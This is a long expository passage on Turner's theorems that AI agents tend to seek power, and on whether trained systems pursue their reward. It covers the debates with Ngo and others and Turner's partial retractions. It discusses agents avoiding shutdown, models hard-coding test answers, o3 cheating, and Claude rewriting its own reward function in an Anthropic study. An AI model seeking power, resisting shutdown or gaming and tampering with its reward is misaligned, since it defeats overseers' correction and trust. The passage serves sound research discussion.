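For a richer example, Turner and Tadepalli used *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The player starts in a room that contains a key and needs the key to get out. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. Turner and Tadepalli asked whether an agent would leave the first room under most reward functions.

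"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" proves that an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge would tend to leave the first room if it chose perfectly. The first agent in the paper assigns a value to every screen the game could show at step 1,000 and brings about the one with the highest value. Many more screens are possible after leaving the room, because there are more rooms to be in, more combinations of items to hold, and more possible scores. The odds in favor of leaving are at least the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that do not, rounded down.

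A reward function that gives every screen its own arbitrary value would look like random noise to a person. Turner and Tadepalli's second agent therefore has only four values, one for each kind of item. If it stays in the room, it can finish with a key or with nothing. If it leaves, it can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. By swapping the key's value with that of each of the other three items, they prove odds of at least 3 to 1 in favor of leaving.

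Turner and Tadepalli gave arguments instead of proofs for algorithms that have to learn the game. DQN, a deep-learning method from 2015, scored zero on the game in published tests. They inferred that it never picked up the first key. It would then have received the same rewards during training whatever the four items were worth, so no change to their values could have made it leave the room.

They then imagined an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. They argued that if it stays in the first room for the key, swapping the values of the key and the sword would make it leave for the sword. But it may leave even without the swap, because by their own account it can finish with both items, which is better than the key alone whenever both have positive value. A learner that reliably found the best ending would leave under all such rewards.

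Turner and Tadepalli thought that Go-Explore, the algorithm that had recently solved the game, was probably much more retargetable than DQN because it can find distant places and record how to return to them. They speculated that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. A training method is useful largely because it can produce agents for many different tasks, which requires that changing the reward changes the outcomes the agent brings about.

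On this view, the agents of 2022 were safe because they could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist their designers, even if their reward called for it. This protection weakens as training improves. Turner and Tadepalli predicted that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning would, for most reward functions, train policies that seek power in the real world. An important step toward this prediction, which they labeled speculation, is that different rewards would give a capable agent different internal goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities. Turner later considered this paper more applicable to real training than the 2021 one, though he had come to distrust part of the framework behind both.

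The evidence for a link between capability and retargetability comes from two algorithms playing one game, and Turner and Tadepalli didn't train either algorithm themselves. The link is plausible in one direction, since a learner that can't reach an outcome can't be redirected to it. But an algorithm could also become more capable within a narrow range of behavior without becoming more retargetable, for instance by learning from better demonstrations.

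### Imitation and pretrained language models

Turner gave imitation learning as a case that the theorems do not cover. An imitator is trained to copy demonstrations, with no utility function that we could shuffle. A designer can still redirect it by changing the demonstrations. But most demonstrations in an orbit would show people doing things that real people do not do, so counting them would be little help in understanding a system that copies real people. It is also hard to get an imitator to do things that its examples do not show. Turner remarked that even a perfect imitator of you may be unable to do a backflip if you can't.

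Developers of large language models use both kinds of training. They first pretrain the model on text, most of it written by people, which is a kind of imitation, and then apply reinforcement learning. Whether the whole process meets Turner's condition depends on how much reinforcement learning can change the pretrained model.

Exploration limits this second stage, because the model learns only from its own attempts. Suppose a pretrained model would produce a certain behavior once in a trillion attempts, and training collects 100 million attempts. The chance that the behavior ever appears is about one in 10,000, and if it does not appear, a reward for it has no effect.

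Researchers disagree about how tight this limit is. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a model's first-attempt accuracy by about two points but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three. The training mostly made the model use its best existing approach more often. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of efficiency gain from a real expansion, in which the trained agent solves a problem the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites work on both sides, including a finding that sampling differently from the original model can match or outperform reinforcement learning.

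There is also evidence that training can expand what a model can do. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes experiments in which models learned strategies that the original model lacked, after long training with periodic resets of the policy. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) had the model write a short strategy in words before acting on it, so that it explored different plans instead of different individual actions. They report that agents trained this way learned tasks too difficult for the original model, in settings including coding and software use. This fits Turner and Tadepalli's suggestion that better exploration makes training more retargetable.

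These studies measure success at tasks, so their findings may not apply to power-seeking. DQN never found the key, but a language model has been trained on many descriptions of people and machines that gather resources or resist being stopped. It may therefore produce such behavior often enough for a reward to reinforce it, even if its capabilities don't expand. The obstacle would then be the bias left by pretraining rather than a lack of exploration.

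How much that bias matters depends on its strength. Suppose there are eleven possible outcomes, one of which is accepting shutdown, and eleven reward functions that each reward a different outcome. Rewarding shutdown makes the model accept it in 99 percent of training runs. Rewarding any other outcome leads to that outcome in only 60 percent of runs, and in the rest the model accepts shutdown anyway. Turner's condition fails because 60 is less than 99, yet ten of the eleven reward functions still make the model more likely than not to avoid shutdown. If the 60 percent were 40 percent, none of them would. So the tendency can be present even when the condition fails, and to find out whether it is, we would need to know how strongly reward can override what the model learned from text.

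Experiments with random rewards suggest that the reward does not always determine what training produces. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a report that the Qwen-Math models improved greatly on a set of mathematics problems after training on rewards unrelated to whether their answers were right. Several other families of models did not show similar gains, and another group of researchers found that such training did not reliably help and sometimes did harm. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the gains occur because some random updates happen to reinforce useful behavior that the prompt can already elicit from the starting model. Where this happens, the result of training depends more on the starting model than on the reward, so shuffling the reward would change little.

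To test Turner's condition directly, researchers could start many training runs from the same pretrained model, shuffle the rewards for a fixed set of outcomes between runs, and record how often training produced a policy that reached each outcome. Turner noted that researchers could test the condition in simulated environments, using a sample of reward functions. The studies of task success and random rewards were not designed to test it.

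*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) comes closer to the subject by examining checkpoints of the language model OLMo-3, which are copies saved at different stages of training. (RLVR is reinforcement learning in which a program can verify the answers.) Checkpoints can show how behavior changes during a training run, but the condition concerns what would have happened under a different reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) finds that researchers have so far proved or measured power-seeking only in formal models and in small grid environments like those Harris used. It says it is still unknown whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost.

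## Training reward and learned goals: does a trained system pursue its reward?

Premise 5 is that a trained system's goal is its training reward. Many writers have taken this to be part of what reinforcement learning means. A standard textbook describes the subject as learning to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning methods typically create a system that seeks to maximize such a signal. Turner believed this during his doctorate but rejected it in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner 2022), an essay that grew out of conversations with the AI researcher Quintin Pope.

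The premise that a trained system pursues its reward can mean two things. Suppose a designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the library. The robot might come to aim at the reward signal itself, and tampering with the sensor that reports its position would then serve that aim just as well as going to the library. Or it might come to aim at being in the library, the state that the reward function scores highly. The power-seeking theorems need only the second kind of aim, because their reward functions score states. Turner argues in his essay that we can't take either aim for granted.

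### What reward does in a policy-gradient update

Suppose a network with parameters θ chooses action *a* in state *s* with probability π(*a* | *s*), and the total reward that follows is G. The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, then makes this change:

change in θ = α × G × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

The last factor is the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability of the chosen action fastest. The learning rate α is a small constant. The reward appears only as a multiplier, which scales how far the parameters move and reverses the direction if the reward is negative.

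The formula comes from trying to increase average reward. Let τ be a complete run of the network, P(τ) its probability and G(τ) its total reward. The average total reward is the sum of P(τ) × G(τ) over all possible runs. Since ∇P = P × ∇ log P, the gradient of this sum is the average of G(τ) × ∇ log P(τ). P(τ) is the product of the probabilities of the network's actions and of the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ. The training program can therefore estimate the gradient without knowing how the environment works, by running the network and multiplying each run's total reward by the gradient of the log probability of its actions.

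Suppose α is 0.5 and the robot at Junction has one adjustable score for the hall and one for the switch. It chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(score). The scores start out equal, so each probability is 1/2, and the robot tries the hall. Many methods subtract a baseline, such as the average reward so far, from the reward and multiply the update by the difference, which researchers call the advantage. The table shows the probability of choosing the hall after one update.

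| Total reward after taking the hall | Without a baseline | With a baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.599 | 0.537 |
| 0.4 | 0.550 | 0.488 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.438 |

With the baseline, a positive reward of 0.4 makes the hall less likely. Adding 10 to every reward and to the baseline would not change any of the probabilities in the last column. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner 2024), a memo written for a retreat, Turner describes reward as roughly a control on the learning rate for each action. He adds in a footnote that PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, multiplies by the advantage rather than the reward.

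The derivation supports both sides of the dispute. The training program adjusts the network toward higher average reward, but nothing in the formula requires the network to represent reward or aim at it. In the comments on Turner's essay, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, suggested distinguishing what the learning algorithm optimizes from what the resulting policy optimizes. Evan Hubinger replied that *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper he co-wrote, had already made this distinction. Turner thought few people had absorbed it.

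### From updates to goals

Turner defines a reward optimizer as a system that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In his example, it would choose getting the reward of eating pizza without eating any over eating pizza without getting the reward. Under this definition, a reward optimizer need not represent reward explicitly.

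The essay then gives an example of how training could produce an agent that pursues reward. If you go out for pizza with friends and take a bite, your brain releases reward. The learning process then strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". The reward does not create thoughts about reward by itself. But if you had already been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the learning process would strengthen that thought too, and after many repetitions you might come to care about reward for its own sake.

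Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do this, which are probably about trash. Later the robot works out that the button has this effect. If it pressed the button itself, it would mostly train itself to press buttons and would put away less trash, so a robot that cares about trash has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner points out that this is an argument from instrumental convergence, since most goals give an agent a reason not to replace them with a desire for reward. He thinks people avoid addictive drugs for similar reasons.

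Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms reach an optimal policy. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of estimated values for every state and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. If you learned this way and a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would eventually reach the entry for your present location, and you would set off to get it. Turner replies that these guarantees depend on conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action at least once, which would soon destroy the agent.

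Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, for two reasons. First, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but the humans it produced do not mainly aim at fitness. Second, training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

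He concludes that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that primarily value their reward signal, and that a reward function is not a statement of how good outcomes are. He allows that agents may have weaker, secondary desires for reward, as many people seem to. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not use a model of the environment to plan. In the version on his website, TurnTrout, he says he would expect similar conclusions for many planning systems, but that much probably depends on how much of the computation is search done when the system makes a decision.

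### What becomes of the theorems

The 2021 theorems remain true because they concern optimal policies, not training. But the essay removes the reason for using an optimal policy for a reward function R to model a system trained on R.

Suppose the robot has learned to turn left after the hall, and that the library was always on the left in training. This policy is optimal on the training map, so we can predict the robot's behavior there perfectly from the optimal policy for R. If someone swaps the two rooms, the optimal policy for R turns right, but the robot may still turn left. Forecasts of power-seeking mostly concern situations like this, which the system did not face in training, such as its first real opportunity to prevent its own shutdown.

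Turner wrote in a later comment that the focus on optimal policies was "a red herring", left over from a time when researchers worked on toy problems small enough for algorithms to find the best policy. On the robot's five-state map, an algorithm that keeps a table and explores enough will find the best policy, but a large network trained on a tiny fraction of the situations it could encounter is not guaranteed to.

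Trained systems could still be unsafe if premise 5 is false. Pope remarked that the trash-collecting robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it would not endorse. The robot would then be seeking power without any interest in reward. To predict this from the theorems, we would have to apply them to the robot's learned goal, and that step depends on premise 3. The 2022 results avoid premise 5 differently, because they require only that changing the reward redirects the outcome of training.

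### Does training favor an aim at reward?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, objected that gradient descent finds policies that get more reward. He argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than a policy of trying to complete the task, so training should come to favor the first.

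We can use the update formula to see what this depends on. Suppose a network follows a reward-focused strategy with probability *p* and a task-focused one otherwise, and that the two earn average rewards of r₁ and r₂. If we treat the strategies as if they were single actions with a score each, which is a large simplification, the gap between their scores changes on average by

2α × *p*(1 − *p*) × (r₁ − r₂)

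Christiano's argument concerns the last factor. If reward perfectly tracked the task in training, the task-focused and reward-focused strategies would earn the same reward, and training would favor neither. Christiano called perfect tracking an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, gave the example of training on human ratings, where a system can almost always do slightly better by working out what would make the rater give the highest score. If the task-focused strategy earns a reward in 95 percent of cases and the reward-focused one in 99 percent, the last factor is 0.04, and updates slightly favor the reward-focused strategy on average.

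Turner argued that if *p* is tiny, so that the network almost never follows the reward-focused strategy, training has almost nothing to reinforce. In this simple model, with the same advantage of 0.04, a strategy that starts with a probability of one in a million needs about 9,000 times as many updates to reach one half as a strategy that starts at one in a hundred. Turner also argued that a habit that already earns the reward leaves little for further training to improve. For example, a child who grabs every lollipop on sight gets no more lollipops by thinking about how rewarding they are.

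Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, described how *p* might rise above zero. If a curious agent receives its reward as one of its inputs, it may notice that its behavior affects the reward and wonder whether to try to increase it. Training would then favor answering yes. Pope objected that policy-gradient training does not look ahead in this way, and that an answer the agent never tries produces no gradient. Matthew Gray thought this would offer little protection, because after the agent first tried harder for reward, it would probably keep doing so.

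Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested that an agent might deliberately keep *p* at zero. An agent that cares about the task after early training, and understands how training changes it, may avoid experiments that would make it care about reward. Daniel Filan doubted this, because training in a complicated environment should reward trying new things in case they turn out to be good. Turner expected the agent's curiosity to become more selective, and used himself as an example. He said he is curious about mathematics but not about a life of crime, because he can see what crime would do to him.

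Michael Cohen disagrees, arguing that a sufficiently advanced agent will have to test competing hypotheses about which events lead to reinforcement, or it will fail at some tasks. Even if the agent thinks the intended goal is much the most likely explanation, an easy test is worth running when it has a long future ahead. Cohen allows exceptions, such as chess, where the intended explanation may be far simpler than any other. His argument assumes that the agent already wants whatever leads to reinforcement and is unsure only what that is. Turner's trash-collecting robot is not uncertain in this way, because it wants the trash put away whatever the button does.

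Turner has since given up one of his replies. Asked why an agent early in training would not think "if I put the trash away, I'll get reward", he had answered that we might as well ask why an agent in a blue room would not think about making the wall blue. That was reasonable for a network that starts with random parameters. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward may be available to reinforce from the start. In the simple model, pretraining raises the starting value of *p*. Turner added in 2025 that training from human feedback may well reinforce such thoughts, and that the question is empirical.

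### Planning systems and AlphaZero

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that the essay's conclusion holds only for an unimportant class of algorithms. Gwern argued that any advanced AI system will plan, as humans do, and that an agent that uses a model of the world to search for rewarding actions does optimize reward.

The argument came to center on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many continuations, uses the network to evaluate the positions they reach, and passes these estimates back up the tree of moves. The network learns from the results of the search and of the games. In training, the reward depends only on who wins.

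In the discussion under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner denied that reward is AlphaZero's target, because its search mostly relies on a learned evaluator that might track something that correlated with reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces. He would agree that the system optimizes reward if it chose moves mainly through a search that scored positions by the reward itself. Gwern answered that the evaluator is only a shortcut. As the search expands, it approaches the complete game tree, in which every final position has its true result, and the evaluator's errors lose their effect. Programs of this kind give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make victory more certain, because the margin of victory doesn't affect their reward.

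Gwern is right that, given enough search, AlphaZero approaches an optimal policy for its game's reward function. For the theorems, this matters more than how AlphaZero is labeled, because it makes an optimal policy a reasonable model of the system in that limit. The model is less accurate when the search stops early, since AlphaZero then still relies on learned estimates. But AlphaZero plans only over board positions and cannot consider tampering with the record of who won, so its play is not evidence that a planner would pursue the reward signal over winning the game.

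Gwern also argues that model-free training can itself produce a network that learns and plans. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward more often, and which lever is better sometimes changes. A simple network with no input might learn to pull the left lever, and after a change it would keep pulling that lever until further training slowly altered its habit. A network with a memory that receives its reward history as input would switch levers after a few failures, perhaps five, even with its parameters frozen after training.

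The number of failures before the network switches levers follows from ordinary reasoning about evidence. Suppose the better lever gives a reward 70 percent of the time and the worse one 30 percent, and the odds that they have just swapped start at 1 to 50. Each failure multiplies these odds by 7/3. They reach about 0.6 to 1 after four failures and about 1.4 to 1 after five, so switching becomes the better choice after the fifth. The network acts as if it had a model of the levers, although the training method contains none.

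This is an exception to the idea that model-free training yields only fixed habits. Turner claimed in his 2024 memo that nobody had used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward. The network with a memory is an obvious candidate for a counterexample, but it does not clearly meet his definition of a reward optimizer. In this game, getting reward is the whole task, so the network never has to choose between reward and the task. It also learned to follow the rewards because they were among its inputs and moved around in training. A commenter in the same discussion thought only capability was missing, since a strong enough agent will do better if it learns methods that adapt to increase reward in new cases.

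### If the algorithm falls short

Another critic of the memo accepted that deep learning often produces a policy that is not optimal for the reward, but did not think this was a reason to worry less. The critic argued that researchers design these algorithms with reward maximization in mind, and that if a system would be dangerous after perfect training, imperfect training is very unlikely to make it safe while leaving it highly capable. The critic compared relying on these imperfections to hoping that a rocket will reach the moon because of errors in our equations of orbital mechanics.

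One reply was that two errors can occasionally cancel. Suppose an AI system could get the highest possible reward by hacking into its own memory, but ordinary exploration would almost never find the necessary steps. By the time the system understood enough to find them, it might have other goals and avoid the hack to protect them, as people avoid addictive drugs. The critic answered that this would only replace one failure with another, because the system's other goals would probably not be the ones people wanted.

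This is persuasive as a point about safety, but it does not support premise 5, because the critic agrees that the trained policy often differs from the optimal one. A forecast that such a system will seek power would have to be based on the goal it learned.

### What trained networks learn

Experiments on small networks show that a system can learn a goal that differs from reaching the states its training rewarded. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The system stays competent in a new situation but uses that competence to pursue the wrong goal. One example is the video-game agent described earlier, which learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

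Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a piece of cheese that always lay near the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the network could still navigate mazes it had never seen, but it often went to the corner instead of the cheese. In 2023, Turner and several co-authors reported that a network of this kind pursued different goals in different situations, and that eleven of its internal channels tracked the position of the cheese. By editing these channels, they could partly control where the network went.

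These results are evidence against the assumption that a system trained on R will seek whatever states R scores highly. They fit Turner's point about the red object, since the corner and the cheese appeared together throughout training. But they concern small networks with no knowledge of what a reward is, and the training did not distinguish the two goals. In the coin game, a little variety in the training levels was enough to correct the goal. A system trained on many varied tasks, with a reward that often distinguishes between possible goals, might learn a goal much closer to what the reward function scores.

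### Reward hacking in language models

Recent language models often find ways to score well without doing what the developer intended. A model asked to write a working function may instead hard-code the answers to the tests. Many people took this as evidence against Turner's essay, and he almost agreed, drafting a post that conceded part of the point.

He then decided that the word "reward" had misled them. In a later essay on TurnTrout, he notes that the usual definition of reward hacking, from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, covers two kinds of behavior. In what he calls specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce outputs that score highly, such as writing in the test answers. In reward optimization, it tries to increase the number for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that calculates it. He argues that people have observed almost only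 specification gaming, while his earlier essay was about reward optimization.

The distinction is a good defense of the claim that systems will not primarily value the reward signal, but it is a weaker reason to reject premise 5 as the theorems use it. The theorems require a system to seek states that the reward function scores highly, whether or not the designer likes those states. A program that passes its tests by cheating is one such state. Specification gaming is therefore some evidence that trained models follow what the reward function measures, but the evidence is limited because a model may have learned a few tricks that worked in training without having a general aim of scoring well.

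The cause of a behavior also matters. The boat in the racing game described earlier circled for points because training had directly reinforced circling, and Turner warns against using it as an example of a system that decides by itself to pursue its reward. Byrnes, in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, raises a similar problem about o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Training may have rewarded lying and cheating directly, because o3 got some answers right that way. Or OpenAI might have used a training process that cheating could not fool, which pushed the model toward getting results ruthlessly, and this might then have turned into cheating once people used it. The behavior would look the same in either case, and Byrnes notes that we don't know which happened.

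A model's written reasoning is not enough to establish whether it pursues reward. Turner lists several explanations for a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X". It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a pattern from texts about AI. It may want reward as a means to some other goal, or it may value reward for its own sake, and only in that last case would it be a reward optimizer.

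Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, as direct evidence. The researchers trained a version of the model Claude on a series of tasks that it could game, gradually leading up to one in which it could rewrite its own reward function. According to Turner, it did so in 8 out of 33,000 cases. He thinks his essay predicted this result.

The result shows that a model with a history of gaming tasks can still rarely tamper with its reward. It provides less evidence about why. The model may not have thought of tampering, may have disapproved of it, or may simply have been doing the task. Turner acknowledges that there is no experimental data on subtler kinds of reward optimization, in which a system doesn't alter the reward function but chooses its actions because they maximize reward. Researchers do not yet have a reliable way to test for such a motive.

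He now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already understand reward when reinforcement learning begins. They may also have absorbed the stereotype that smart AI systems always want more reward, and may imitate it. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

But he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimizer by accident. He says a published result would prove him wrong if it showed that a system, after standard reinforcement learning, chose getting more reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting more reward. It would have to do so in over 70 percent of cases, across varied tasks, and its developers must not have told it to maximize reward or trained it on examples of doing so. The system must also try to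 influence the reward signal, which includes deceiving the process that assigns it. This condition may be hard to apply, because a model that writes in test answers to fool a grader could be described as gaming the task or as deceiving the process.

Turner also doubts that, even if such a system appeared, researchers could reproduce its motive in a model trained on no text about AI, or otherwise show that reinforcement learning alone produced the motive.

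## What the author withdrew and what he kept

Turner withdrew a claim about what his proofs describe, namely that the optimal policy for a reward function is a good model of a system trained with that reward. He has never said that the proofs are wrong. Summaries can easily overstate his change of mind, because he made some of his boldest claims for the theorems and some of his harshest criticisms of them within two years of each other, and the criticisms do not all concern the same paper.

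### Where the word "optimal" went missing

The 2021 theorems concern optimal policies, as the paper's title makes clear. But in the introduction, Turner and colleagues proposed optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalize "highly intelligent agents" and expected later work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn. They warned that learned policies are rarely optimal, but added that reinforcement learning researchers aim to bring them closer to optimal and that the key conclusions would probably generalize. A reader who accepted all this could replace "optimal policies" with "highly intelligent agents" without noticing that this required a further step.

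Turner sometimes took this step himself. In a 2019 post about the first preprint, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he concluded that avoiding shutdown is convergently instrumental in any MDP that represents a real-world task and contains a shutdown state. On AXRP in September 2021, he used the theorems to argue that very few objectives would avoid catastrophe if an AI system ranked all the outcomes it could bring about and chose the best one.

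In the abstract of his dissertation, dated 23 June, Turner (2022) wrote that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. Within a few lines, he moved to a forecast that an agent would very probably resist correction, a forecast that also depends on premises 3, 4 and 5.

Other writers have dropped the word "optimal" too. A later paper on goals learned in training cites both of Turner's papers as showing that most reward functions "incentivize reinforcement learning agents" to seek power. A philosophical critique of the power-seeking argument lists the 2021 paper, along with works by Bostrom and Carlsmith, as a source for the claim that artificial agents with a wide variety of goals will be motivated to seek power and so disempower humanity. Turner and Tadepalli kept the word when they summarized the earlier result, writing that most reward functions "have optimal policies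 which seek power over the future". These few examples don't show how common the omission is.

### The exchange with Richard Ngo

Ngo had raised the problem with Turner well before Turner accepted it. They discussed it in comments on the forum LessWrong, apparently around 2020. Turner had proved his first theorems by then, but he said only that results for non-optimal agents might be possible, and he did not work them out until 2021.

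Turner began by saying that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. Ngo replied that this depends on how the agent develops. A highly intelligent planner with no goals yet would probably develop such goals if it were trained on a random reward function. But a network that started with random parameters would probably get stuck in some mediocre pattern of behavior early on and never form a concept of a goal.

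Turner explained that he had mostly been discussing optimal policies. Ngo answered that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, and gave humans as an example. The optimal policy for a human would be the arrangement of neurons that is best for reproductive fitness, and someone with it would probably be born knowing an enormous amount. This doesn't help us predict what actual people do.

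Ngo mainly argued that an optimal policy is a different kind of thing from skill, though the two look alike in very simple cases. He compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet. For the five-state robot, the sheet needs entries only for Junction and Hall, and any competent robot would take the actions listed. But for a robot whose state is a black-and-white image of 8 by 8 pixels, a complete sheet needs 2^64 entries, about 18 billion billion. A skilled system has no such sheet and has to rely on general methods that sometimes fail.

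He thought that drawing conclusions about AI from optimal policies was like drawing conclusions about intelligence from Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone could say. He also denied that we need to understand optimal behavior before drawing conclusions about AI. He knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but he could still say that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, would not take over the world.

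One of Turner's defenses was that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy. Ngo replied that almost none of these proofs hold for neural networks, so they don't cover the systems that matter. Turner then compared his theory to the physicist's joke about assuming a spherical cow. He argued that it is better to start with the sphere and ask which differences from a real cow matter than to refuse to model the cow at all. He also said that it is easier to prove things about optimal behavior than about nearly optimal behavior.

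Ngo answered that Turner's model was so extreme an idealization that it didn't predict what Turner thought it did. He compared it to a spherical cow of infinite weight, which would turn into a black hole and swallow the hill instead of rolling down it.

Turner accepted that optimal policies can mislead us in this way. Suppose that, because of the laws of physics, any agent that performed a certain convoluted series of actions would gain godlike power. Those actions would be optimal for the vast majority of goals, but we should not expect a real system to take them, because it would probably never discover them. He thought shutdown was different because even people can see that most goals are better served by staying on, so a more intelligent system could see it too. Similarly, he did not know how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he could confidently predict that Kasparov would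 not let him give checkmate in two moves.

This is a good argument, and it applies even to a system that isn't optimal, as long as the system has a goal and can predict that shutdown would interfere with it. But Omohundro had already made that argument with his chess robot. The theorems add a count of the goals for which it holds.

Ngo's last objection was to using that count. He said that instrumental convergence is about how a system pursues the goals it has learned, which may be very different from the range of possible reward functions. If neural networks easily learned to follow rules but rarely learned to plan toward outcomes because doing so was very hard, training on almost any reward function would produce systems that do well at their tasks without developing convergent instrumental goals. Turner agreed that this was an important part of the issue, but he remained "highly skeptical"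 that his idealized theory made people worse at reasoning about the subject.

He later added a note to the thread saying that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies and that he himself had been "very wrong to disagree". He called his failure to listen a serious error that had made his work much less impactful. The note is undated, but in it he distinguishes a system's internal utility function from the reward function, as he did in his 2022 essay, so he probably wrote it in 2022 or later.

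Ngo rejects optimal policies as a model but still takes seriously the danger that AI systems will seek power. In a position paper, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue that if developers train artificial general intelligence the way they train today's most capable models, it could learn misaligned goals and pursue them using power-seeking strategies. Their argument relies on goals that a system represents internally and carries into situations beyond its training, not on optimal policies.

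### Turner's verdicts on his own papers

Turner's first public corrections were modest. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli said they were using "reward function" somewhat loosely when they implied that it reasonably describes a trained agent's goals, and they cited Turner's essay on reward from that year. Turner said he had also added disclaimers about this to the 2021 paper, which made the updated version "at least passable". The revised preprint appeared in January 2023.

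The caveats in the original 2021 text were about partial observability and suboptimal policies. Turner and colleagues did not warn there that a trained system's goal might differ from its training reward.

Turner was more direct in a post presenting the 2022 paper. He wrote that the 2021 paper "super strongly" makes the mistake of treating reward as the system's target, and that the 2022 paper makes it less strongly. He called the optimal-policy setting a misleading way to think about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He had hesitated to share the new results because he thought the usual worries about utility maximization were subtly misguided and feared reinforcing them.

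But in the same post he said he was still proud of the first paper and thought it well written within its scope. He found the theory in the second paper beautiful and thought that, unlike the first, it "actually has a shot" at applying to realistic agents and training processes. He also thought it was the better paper for explaining concerns about power-seeking to other machine-learning researchers.

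His tone became harsher in 2023. Discussing someone else's theorem about trained agents, he wrote that he regretted each of the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking work and sometimes fantasized about retracting one or both papers. He wished someone had raised the objections he now held before he spent that time.

On 16 May 2023, Turner added a notice to his 2019 post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, in which he called it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He said the post gave a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and he expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had first absorbed his 2022 essay. This verdict applies to the 2019 post. In the same notice, he wrote that the 2022 paper had moved away from optimal policies and treated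 reward functions more realistically. The copy of the post on his own website has a different notice. It warns that treating reward functions as "specifying goals" is a misconception that can seriously damage a reader's understanding of how AI works, but it doesn't call the work irrelevant.

In early 2024, Turner tried to explain how he and others had gone wrong. *Dreams of AI alignment* (Turner 2024) draws on an old memo about programmers who give a routine a name like "UNDERSTAND" and then fool themselves into thinking it understands something. The memo recommends calling the routine something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone is still convinced that it understands. Turner thought that "reward", "agent", "optimal" and "power-seeking" had misled AI safety researchers in the same way.

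One of his examples, "discount rate", is directly relevant to the theorems. In the theorems, γ describes how much an agent values later reward. In training, γ is a multiplier the training program uses to calculate updates, and the trained network won't necessarily weigh its own future in the same way. A robot trained with γ at 0.9 may have learned only to turn left after the hall, a habit that doesn't involve weighing the future.

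Turner estimated in the comments that such "word games" had probably wasted about 3,000 hours of his life. Some readers thought he blamed the words too much. One agreed that the terms are suggestive but denied that the better arguments for AI risk depend on them. This reader said we could replace "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" in an argument by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra and lose nothing. Another suggested that when a word has led someone into a mistake, critics should spell out its meaning and show where the reasoning fails.

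If we replace "optimal policy" with "policy that collects the most discounted reward" in the 2021 theorems, every proof still works. It becomes less plausible, though, that such policies are a reasonable model of highly intelligent agents, as the introduction suggests. Turner's complaint about vocabulary is therefore a good criticism of how he and others interpreted the theorems, but not of the mathematics.

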